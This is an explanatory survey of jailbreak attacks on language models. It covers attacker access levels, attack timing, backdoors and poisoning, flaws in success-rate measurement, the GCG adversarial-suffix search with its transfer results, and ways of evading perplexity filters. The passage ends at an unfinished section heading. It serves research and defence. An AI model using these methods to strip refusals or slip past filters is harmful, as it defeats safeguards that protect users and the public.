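# Jailbreak attack settings: access to the model, timing of the attack, and the defences each calls for

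## What an attacker can see and when the attack happens

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. A typical example is a request for help building a weapon. Some jailbreaks require a full copy of the model and many processors, while others require only a web browser. A few begin months before anyone types the harmful request.

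Most of that variation comes from differences in how much of the model the attacker can see and when in the model's life the attack happens. These two factors also largely determine which defences could work. A company can filter what passes through its own servers, but it can't control what happens on someone else's computer.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that are often a whole word and sometimes part of one. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

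$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. When $T$ is close to zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and as $T$ rises, it picks other tokens more often. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. A refusal is generated the same way, as a likely continuation of a certain kind of request, so at ordinary temperatures the same request can be refused on one try and answered on the next.

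The scores depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. A gradient lists how much a result would change if each number used to compute it changed slightly. To make a good answer more probable during training, a developer computes the gradient of its probability with respect to the weights and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that raises that probability, repeating this across a huge number of examples. An attacker can instead leave the weights unchanged and compute the gradient with respect to the *input*, which shows which changes to a request would make a compliant answer more likely. This calculation requires a copy of the weights.

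*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It illustrates the stages of training with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of raw internet text. In supervised fine-tuning, it continues this training on a small, carefully made set of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. Developers have since added stages, but refusals still come mostly from the later stages. Some of the ideal answers are refusals, and the ratings reward refusing where the developer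 wants it.

By the time refusal training begins, the model has already learned from internet text, including any dangerous chemistry in it. Refusal training mostly changes when the model reveals that knowledge, and leaves it in the weights. Vassilev and colleagues therefore describe attackers as trying to "recover or re-enable" capabilities that the model still has. Companies that host a model on their own servers often also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model or internal detector that blocks harmful inputs or outputs.

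### Goal, knowledge, capability and budget

The claim that a model resists jailbreaks means little without a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources.

The goal in a jailbreak is to misuse the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer's intent, from prompt injections, in which a third party works against the user's intent. Some jailbreak attackers want a single answer, while others want a universal jailbreak, which is one attack that works across many different harmful requests.

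An attacker's knowledge can include the defence as well as the model. Computer security conventionally assumes that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle that dates back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. Capability is what the attacker can do, such as send requests, insert text into the training data or alter the weights.

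The last choice is the attacker's budget, which researchers set quite differently. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They do not consider a defence secure in the way that cryptography is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests at the UK AI Security Institute, instead reports how many hours of effort attacks took. Attacks succeeded against every frontier model, but they took around five hours for requests about biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. Whether a defence can be broken at all matters most when one determined attacker is enough to cause a disaster, but for a company facing thousands of casual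 attackers, an increase from ten minutes to seven hours is a large improvement.

### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. With black-box access "with logits", more commonly called grey-box access, the attacker sends inputs and gets back the model's scores for the possible next tokens, with or without the finished text. With plain black-box access, the attacker sends inputs and sees only the generated text, as anyone with an account does in a chat window.

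The level of access determines how well an attacker can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Suppose an attacker rewords a refused request and gets the same refusal. With text alone, the attacker can't tell which attempt came closer to working. With scores, the attacker might see that the chance of a compliant opening has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, and keep the new wording. With gradients, the attacker can estimate which changes are promising before trying them, as the greedy coordinate gradient attack does.

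Less feedback makes the search slower but doesn't necessarily stop it. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same levels of feedback in older work on classifiers, the programs that sort images or emails into categories. Attackers who saw confidence scores could use them to estimate gradients. Attackers who saw only the final label could still succeed, and recent attacks of this kind usually need fewer than a thousand queries. In the extreme case for language models, the attacker learns only one bit per query, which is whether a safeguard classifier blocked the input. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, presents an automated attack that works with only that bit.

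Some attackers have no access to the target before the attack, though they may have full access to another model. *One Leak Away* (2025) adds a "no-box" access level for them. In the case it studies, a company fine-tunes a publicly released pretrained model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) and keeps the result private, while the attacker has full access to the public parent. The attack then depends on transfer, its success on a model other than the one it was built on. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also allows for transfer. It excludes white-box search from its threat model, but counts the prompts that such a search produces on one model as black-box attacks on another.

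Sources define grey-box access differently. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, it means that the attacker sees limited signals such as token probabilities. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for any partial knowledge, such as knowing the weights but not the training data. By that definition, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and change) would strictly be a grey-box target, since developers seldom release the training data. Yet they refer elsewhere in the same document to "ready white-box access" to such models. Here, white-box access means having the weights, whatever the attacker knows about the training data.

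The provider of a hosted model partly decides how much access an attacker has. Vassilev and colleagues note that services differ in whether they return token probabilities and in how much control they give users over generation settings such as temperature. A provider can withdraw these features, but customers who use them for honest purposes would lose them too.

### When the attack happens

NIST's taxonomy divides attacks by timing into attacks on training and attacks on a deployed model. Attacks on training need to be divided further by who does the training.

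Before release, the developer trains the model, and an attacker can only influence it by data poisoning, which means placing corrupted examples in the training data. Developers collect far more text from a vast range of web sources than anyone could read, and many also gather examples and ratings from large numbers of people. UK AISI concluded from joint experiments with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that poisoning "may be easier than previously believed".

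After a model's release, an attacker can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can do this on their own hardware. A customer of a hosted model can sometimes do something similar through a fine-tuning service, by uploading examples for the provider to train the model on. Both methods, like poisoning, are training-time attacks because they change the model's weights.

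Inference-time attacks happen while the model is in use, and the attacker changes only the input, not the weights. Most people think of these attacks when they hear the word "jailbreak."

| Time of attack | What the attacker alters | Access the attack requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Part of the training data | Influence over a data source; no weights and no queries |
| After release | The weights | A copy of the weights, or an account with a fine-tuning service |
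| During use | The input | Any level: weights and gradients, output scores, text only, or one blocked-or-not bit |

More access to the model doesn't consistently go with earlier or later attacks, as backdoors show. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or pattern. Vassilev and colleagues mention backdoors whose trigger phrase works as a universal jailbreak. Whoever plants one needs influence over the training data but doesn't need to see the model's weights. Months later, once the developer has trained and released the model, the same person needs only a chat window to use the backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only kind in the older literature on classifiers that requires control of both the training data and the input at the time of use.

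An attacker's access to a model does not determine when the attack happens. Someone who downloads a model has white-box access and can attack at inference time, by searching for an input that gets past the refusals, or at training time, by retraining the model so that it answers plain requests. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights without ever seeing them. Restricting access may therefore do nothing about the timing of attacks, and vice versa. For example, a provider that stops returning token probabilities makes it harder to search for inputs but does nothing about a backdoor already in the model.

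### Does fine-tuning count as a jailbreak?

Researchers disagree about which attacks count as jailbreaks. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) treats adversarial fine-tuning as a distinct category of white-box jailbreak, and *SoK* puts malicious fine-tuning among the white-box attacks. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, also include backdoors and other tampering with a model during training.

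A second systematization abbreviated *SoK*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (May 2026), sets much narrower limits on the attacker. They allow full access to the weights for designing prompts, but no access to the training data and no fine-tuning. They also exclude pre-filled answers, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. They want to study failures that come from the model's own behaviour and not from outside manipulation. NIST's taxonomy is similarly narrow. It defines a jailbreak as an attack made through prompts and lists "fine-tuning circumvention" separately, under the same goal of misuse.

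The narrow definition suits a study of prompts, but readers may forget what it leaves out. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, restricts its jailbreak test to single prompts from an attacker with no access to the weights. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes training-time attacks, changes to the weights and poisoned data, yet all eight systems it tested are open-weight models. A company can use a good score to judge how such a model may behave behind a chat window, but not how it will behave after someone downloads and retrains it. The broad definition seems more useful for choosing defences, because the harmful answer is the same however the attacker got it.

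### Measuring success, and why the numbers rarely match

The usual measure is the attack success rate: the share of attempted requests on which an attack works, under a stated way of judging success. For $n$ harmful requests and up to $K$ responses to each,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some response to request } i \text{ passes the judge}\big]$$

The bracket contributes 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. The rate is the share of requests for which at least one of $K$ tries succeeds, so it depends heavily on $K$. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about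 60% over 90 tries even though the attack has not improved.

Published comparisons have made this mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for the greedy coordinate gradient attack. The 89% took the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% took a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model from Meta, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study with a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model.

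Some of that 83% is probably due to the choice of requests, since not all of them clearly call for a refusal. The set includes questions about how to use adult dating apps, which no reasonable policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of its ten requests on political activities clearly violated OpenAI's rules.

The choice of judge can change the result even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language for which little training text exists. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, found that these attacks worked in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4 of the 150 as successes, or 2.7%. The results differed partly because many responses only translated the request back into English, as 31 of 50 did in one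 batch. For an attack built on nested fiction, the language model was the more lenient judge, with a success rate of 37.3%, while a third judge, a trained classifier, found no successes. The study has no human labels to show which was right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) does compare judges with human labels, and its six methods differ substantially in how well they agree with people, although most run on the same underlying model.

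Nor does it help to use one judge throughout if its mistakes fall unevenly. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The measured rate is then, on average,

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it passes by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on one system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. The systems look different and are equally safe.

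The target's set-up affects how often an attack succeeds, even when the attack, the requests and the judge stay the same. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, to give the model an ordinary personality trait such as conscientiousness. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 2% to 58%, while a different attack's rate on a newer Llama model fell from 54% to as low as 2%. These models, like most in this line of work, are small and by now rather old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, although the arithmetic of repeated tries and faulty judges applies to any model.

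Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. Xu and colleagues object to relying on the success rate at all, since two attacks with the same rate may differ in how reliably they work when repeated and how well they transfer to other models.

Comparing each system with itself avoids some of this. Maple and colleagues give each system the same requests in plain and then jailbroken form, score both sets of responses with the same evaluators, and report the difference. Across their eight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbroken requests. This might be real robustness, but Maple and colleagues think the models may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the evaluators may have misjudged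 the responses.

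## Suffix optimisation with access to the weights

Until the middle of 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, inventing a role or scene that led the model away from its refusals. Researchers had long used gradients to fool image classifiers automatically, but this mostly failed on language models. An attacker can make a pixel one per cent brighter but can only swap a token for a different token, so there are no small changes for a gradient to guide. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search that did work, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, which is text chosen by automated search to make the model comply. The suffix is usually gibberish to a human reader.

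GCG is now a historical baseline, but it remains the clearest example of what an attacker gains from access to a model's weights. Dozens of later methods build on it.

### What the search tries to minimise

A computer can't search for "compliance" directly, so the attacker needs a number for it to lower. The probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor choice, since any request has many possible answers and a suffix tuned to one of them would be useless for other requests. Zou and colleagues instead target the beginning of the answer. They look for a suffix that makes the model likely to open with an affirmative phrase restating the request. If $x$ is the request with its suffix and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ are the tokens of that opening, the search minimises

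$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

This quantity, called the loss, is zero when the model is certain to open that way, about 2.3 when the probability is one in ten, and about 13.8 when it is one in a million.

The method works because a model generates each token from everything before it, so a model that has already written a compliant opening will probably continue to comply. The opening has to restate the request because a suffix could also make a bare "sure" likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke, and the model would then answer that request instead.

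A low loss is still only a proxy for a harmful answer, and either can occur without the other. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of Google's Gemma models reached the target opening fairly quickly and then refused straight afterwards. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that many suffixes raised the success rate even when the researchers had already written the affirmative opening for the model, so those suffixes must do more than force the first few words.

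### What the gradients buy

The suffixes in the original experiments are 20 tokens long, and the models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. Even an attacker who changes one token at a time has $20 \times 32{,}000 = 640{,}000$ swaps to choose from, and must run the model on a swap to learn its exact effect.

At each step, GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at every position. This single calculation estimates how much each of the 640,000 possible swaps would lower the loss. GCG then randomly samples 512 swaps from the most promising ones, runs the model on each to find the true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues run 500 steps.

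The whole attack therefore makes 256,000 tests, fewer than half the number needed to check every possible swap at a single step. Checking every swap at every step would take 320 million tests, so using the gradient reduces the number of tests by a factor of 1,250.

The swaps still have to be tested because the gradient ranks them only roughly. It describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Earlier methods that relied more heavily on gradients, by treating text as continuous, never got either model in the original experiments to produce an exact target string. AutoPrompt, a close relative of GCG, also ranks swaps and tests a sample, but it picks one position in advance and considers swaps only there. With the same number of tests per step, AutoPrompt got the model Vicuna to produce 25% of the target strings, and GCG got it to produce 88%.

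Even with this shortcut, the attack takes a lot of computation. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) count 513,000 model evaluations for a search against two models at once, and estimate that GCG needs five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

### Results on the attacked model

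An attacker would rather run the search once than once per request. To get a universal jailbreak, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for 25 harmful requests and search for one suffix that lowers the total, adding each new request only when the suffix works on the earlier ones. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the resulting suffix worked on 88% of the 25 requests used in the search and 84% of 100 held-out requests. On Vicuna-7B, the figures were 100% and 98%. The small gap between the two sets means that the suffix suppressed refusals fairly generally, not just on the requests used to find it.

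Later researchers have had trouble reaching success rates this high on Llama-2. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports GCG success rates of 21.7% on the requests used in the search and 19.5% on new ones, with requests from the HarmBench benchmark and a trained classifier as the judge. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) describes three suffixes built against the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 together, two of which got no harmful responses from either model. Some of the difference comes from the requests and the judge, for the reasons given in the previous section. But the search also starts from random choices and gets stuck in different places on different runs, so 84% is better read as what a good run can achieve than as what an attacker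 should expect.

### Transfer to models the attacker can't see

GCG became famous for a result on models whose weights Zou and colleagues did not have. They optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, and sent these suffixes with 388 harmful requests to the commercial systems of the time.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
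| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with one suffix, built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success with any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

All five models are long superseded. The figures here come from the paper's table and differ slightly from those in its text. The last row counts a request as a success if any one of four suffixes worked, which inflates the success rate, as in other repeated attacks. The PaLM-2 figure is inflated further because each suffix got eight responses, allowing up to 32 tries per request. Success rates for a single suffix are lower, but 47% is still a large effect on a model that complied with under 2% of the plain requests.

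Transfer makes the distinction between white-box and black-box access less important. A company that keeps its weights secret prevents outsiders from computing gradients on its model, but an attacker can still optimise a suffix on a model with public weights, where nobody is monitoring, and send the company only the finished request. A provider that looks for accounts making thousands of failed attempts would not detect this. Secret weights therefore protect a model only to the extent that it differs from the models anyone can download.

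Zou and colleagues suspect that their suffixes worked best on the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) supports the broader idea that jailbreaks transfer better between similar models. It tests a fixed set of jailbreaks of various kinds across 380 pairings of 20 open-weight models, and measures how similarly the two models in each pair represent the same ordinary prompts internally. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones, so a provider can't rely on its model's differences to prevent transfer.

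Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism inside the model. They rely on an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) about activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers while reading a prompt. If one averages the activations for harmful requests and subtracts the average for harmless ones, the result is a "refusal direction" $v$. Adding $v$ to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues measure how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal,

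$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v\rangle$$

where $a$ stands for the activations and the angle brackets measure how far they point along $v$. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small models and tried each suffix on the 99 requests for which it had not been built. Suffixes with a larger push carried over to more requests, and requests that lay less far along the refusal direction to begin with were easier to jailbreak. How similar two requests were in meaning hardly mattered. If a suffix works mainly by suppressing a general refusal signal, it makes sense that it would work on unrelated requests, and perhaps on other models that have learned a similar signal.

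### Why a longer search can transfer worse

More optimisation lowers the loss on the models used in the search, but it doesn't always make the suffix work better on other models. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix against four open models and tested it on black-box models during the run. Transfer improved in the first half, while the loss was dropping quickly, then got worse in the second half as the loss levelled off. They interpret this as overfitting. Early steps probably find weaknesses that many models share, while later steps reduce the loss slightly further by exploiting weaknesses specific to the models used in the search.

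Suffixes can also transfer between requests on a single model. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested 15 suffixes from five models on requests they had not been built for. Those with a loss of 1.5 or more, a poor result by the search's own measure, worked on 71.3% of the other requests, and one of them performed best overall. Fifteen suffixes is a small sample, but the result fits Ball and colleagues' observation that a suffix sometimes fails on its own request and works on others.

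An attacker with no access to the target can judge a suffix only by its loss on the model used to optimise it, and past some point that loss is no longer a good guide to whether the suffix will work on the target. A few queries to the target would show whether it works, but the provider could then see the attack.

### Later studies found transfer unreliable

Meade and colleagues tested the claim of universal transfer on 13 open models. They built three suffixes on each of the three combinations of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful responses compared with plain requests. Some suffixes transferred to some models, but the average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and a version of Starling-7B. Suffixes built on one size of Llama-2, 7B or 13B, did not transfer even to the other.

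Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They attribute the pattern to how developers had trained the models. The resistant models had been trained on preferences between answers, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Vicuna, Guanaco and the other easy targets had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, if at all. On this view, the 2023 results depended a good deal on testing models that were easy to attack. Meade and colleagues add that transferable suffixes for the harder models may well exist, but that they are hard to find reliably with GCG.

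Newer results mostly agree. *TAO-Attack* (2026), an improved relative of GCG, built a universal suffix on Vicuna that worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its success on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low, so GPT-3.5 increasingly looks like the exception. Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes built on a well-defended Llama model worked better on a weaker Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. Attackers would most like to go the other way, from weak open models to strong closed ones. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tried this with prompt injections in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, planting optimised text in the emails and documents that an AI agent reads. Injections built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

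Tokenisation also limits which models a suffix can be built against at once. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) points out that adding up gradients generally requires the models to divide text into the same tokens. The source models therefore tend to be closely related. Gradient-free searches, covered with attacks on hosted models in the next section, avoid this restriction.

### When the target's parent is public

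The evidence so far suggests that attacks transfer best between closely related models, and many commercial models are closely related to one that anyone can download. *One Leak Away*, by Tan, Wen and colleagues, measures how much protection a company gets from keeping its fine-tuned version of a public model private. The attacker knows which public model the company started from but has no access to the fine-tuned version before the attack.

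Tan, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned eight public chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, each on five ordinary tasks such as following instructions, writing code and solving school mathematics. They call these parent models "pretrained", although the developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. Against a fine-tuned model, jailbreaks built with GCG on its parent worked considerably better than jailbreaks built on unrelated models, but much less well than jailbreaks built on the fine-tuned weights themselves. On the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded on 24.4% of requests when it ran on the parent and 47.4% when it ran on the fine-tuned weights.

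The researchers also designed an attack for this setting, and its results are more worrying. They fine-tuned their own copies of the parent, recorded which jailbreaks still worked on the copies, and trained simple classifiers to predict this from the parent's activations. In the deeper layers of Llama-2-7B, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more, even for a copy that the classifiers had not been trained on. The attack used these predictions to guide its search. Its average success rates ranged from 62.6% to 89.0% across the eight parent models, and on every one it did better than GCG with full access to the fine-tuned model. If that holds up, a company that privately fine-tunes a public model should assume that attackers can study the new model's weaknesses almost as well as if the company had published its weights.

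By contrast, *Snare* (2026) finds that suffixes transfer much less well between a base model and versions adapted with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since plain GCG also lost about half its success in *One Leak Away*. The shared internal structure seems to survive fine-tuning, but an attack has to target it deliberately. Tan, Wen and colleagues also built a defence from the same internal signals, and report that it reduces this kind of transfer without making the fine-tuned model less useful.

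### Filtering improbable text

Gibberish is easy to recognise, and this gives the provider of a hosted model an obvious defence. A language model already assigns a probability to every token in a text, so it can also measure how surprising a prompt is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The provider picks a threshold and treats any prompt above it as suspicious. A short stretch of nonsense may barely raise the average of a long, normal request, so a stricter version divides the prompt into short windows and checks the one with the highest perplexity.

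Jain and colleagues tested both versions of the filter against GCG suffixes on five open models. The windowed filter caught every attack, and the plain one let through 1% on one model and none on the others. They then tried to evade the filter by adding perplexity to the quantity that the search minimises. GCG optimised the two goals together poorly. As the weight on perplexity rose, the attack's success rate soon fell below that of plain harmful requests with no attack. At the highest weight where the attack was still useful, only about 20% of the suffixes got past the windowed filter. Shorter suffixes evaded the filter somewhat more often, but even the best length got past it only about a third of the time.

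The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues consider this rate untenable if the provider rejects every flagged prompt, so they suggest sending flagged prompts to further checks instead. The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the threshold, which they had set using a list of short harmful requests. *LatentBreak* (2025) set the threshold so that only 0.5% of a set of harmless prompts would exceed it, and the filter still easily detected suffix-optimisation attacks.

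This works only if someone other than the attacker runs the filter. A person who has downloaded the model will leave the filter out and, as Jain and colleagues remark, could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which would make a suffix unnecessary.

### Fluent attacks

Attackers can evade a filter for improbable text by writing probable text, and some never wrote anything else. *LatentBreak* rewords the harmful request instead of adding a suffix, and the filter that caught GCG missed it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of jailbreaks in fluent language. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 of the jailbreaks had succeeded. This was expected, because the filter's inventors had said it would not work on prompts written by people.

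Suffixes can also be made fluent, at least as measured by perplexity. *FLRT* (2024) found that a search that rewards low perplexity tends to produce strings that the scoring model rates as natural but a person would call nonsense. Readable text takes extra constraints, but the attacker doesn't necessarily need it, because perplexity filters use the same measure as the search. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG, and they passed perplexity filters that stopped GCG. The advantage disappeared against a filter that judged the meaning of the model's answers, which is one reason providers now rely more on safeguard classifiers than on perplexity.

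Boreiko and colleagues, whose work appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, turned the filter into a common test for attacks. Published attacks differ greatly in how natural they look, and perplexity scores from different language models aren't comparable. So they built a much simpler yardstick, an n-gram model, which only counts how often short sequences of tokens occur. Theirs uses pairs. From a corpus of a trillion tokens, they estimate the probability of token $b$ after token $a$ as

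$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ is followed by } b}{\text{number of times } a \text{ occurs}}$$

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. An attack counts only if its perplexity under this model stays below a fixed limit in every window of eight tokens. They set the limit high enough for 99.9% of normal text to pass. Checking a prompt requires only looking up numbers in a table, and one can see exactly which pairs raised the alarm. For example, the successful GCG suffixes that got through the filter on Llama-2-7B drew unusually often on pairs typical of Reddit.

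Unmodified GCG failed almost completely against this filter. Boreiko and colleagues then changed each attack so that it searched only text that would pass. Averaged over ten models, GCG succeeded 28% of the time without the filter, and the adjusted version succeeded 24% of the time with it. Three attacks designed to produce fluent text from the start did worse, succeeding 10% to 19% of the time with the filter. GCG was therefore nearly as effective when it could not use gibberish.

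These rates are lower than those in earlier papers. On Llama-2-7B, GCG with a separate suffix for each request reached 56% in the original experiments and 36% here, without the filter. Boreiko and colleagues used HarmBench requests, a trained judge and a system prompt that stresses safety, and each could explain part of the drop. The one large exception to their main finding of lower success rates is a random search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients. It averaged 89% without the filter and 82% with it, including 80% or more on every Llama 3 model tested.

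Boreiko and colleagues also disagree with Jain and colleagues about what the earlier failures to beat the filter meant. On Llama-2-7B, the random search succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter, but it needed about four and a half times as much computation when the filter used the language model's own perplexity as when it used pair counts. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that filters based on a language model create a false sense of security, because researchers with limited computing resources give up before the attack succeeds. Jain and colleagues had argued that increasing the computation an attack needs is useful in itself, and had left open whether better search methods would change their results. Both views can be right. At this lenient threshold, the perplexity filter made the attack take about seven times as much computation as it did with no filter and lowered its success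 rate from 90% to 62%, which is enough to hinder a casual attacker but not to stop a serious one.

A stricter threshold blocks more attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the limit so that only 95% of normal text passed, the random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Few providers could accept treating one in twenty normal texts as an attack, and these errors would be more common in some languages than others. Even the lenient version of the pair-count filter, built mostly from English text, rejected 29% of requests translated into German and 69% of those translated into Finnish.

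### Gradient attacks in 2025 and 2026

GCG as published in 2023 is a weak attack on recent models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran it on three open-weight models and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. It succeeded on 62.6% of requests to a Qwen model with half a billion weights, 39.9% for a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B was about 12% on requests for harmful code. Tan, Li and colleagues attribute the decline to size, but the three models also come from different developers with different safety training. The search was also shorter than in the original work, with about 20,000 tests per attack instead of 256,000. The result shows that a short GCG run has little success against a modern model of moderate size, but not how well a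 longer run would work.

Nasr and colleagues reached a similar judgement after using several kinds of attack on a range of defences. They call current gradient methods "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. Hofer and colleagues came to the same view by comparing the two approaches on a small Qwen model. Prompt injections found with GCG worked 24.1% of the time, while those written and revised by another language model, without access to gradients, worked 45.2% of the time. They attribute GCG's lower success rate to the instability of its search under a reasonable budget.

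Boreiko and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with GCG ahead of attacks written by a language model. The two studies used different tasks and different models to write the attacks. Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model from 2023, while Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues also found that more capable models write more effective injections, as long as they don't refuse to help. Attacks written by language models therefore improve with each new generation of models, while gradient search doesn't automatically improve with them.

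In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents started from a library of published white-box attacks and devised new ones that beat more than 30 existing methods. The new attacks still require gradients from a model whose weights the attacker holds. Much of GCG's recent weakness may lie in its search procedure rather than in the idea of optimising a suffix. A developer who tests an open-weight model with the 2023 version of GCG and sees a 4% success rate has learned little about what a better search would find.

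## Attacks that only send queries to a hosted model

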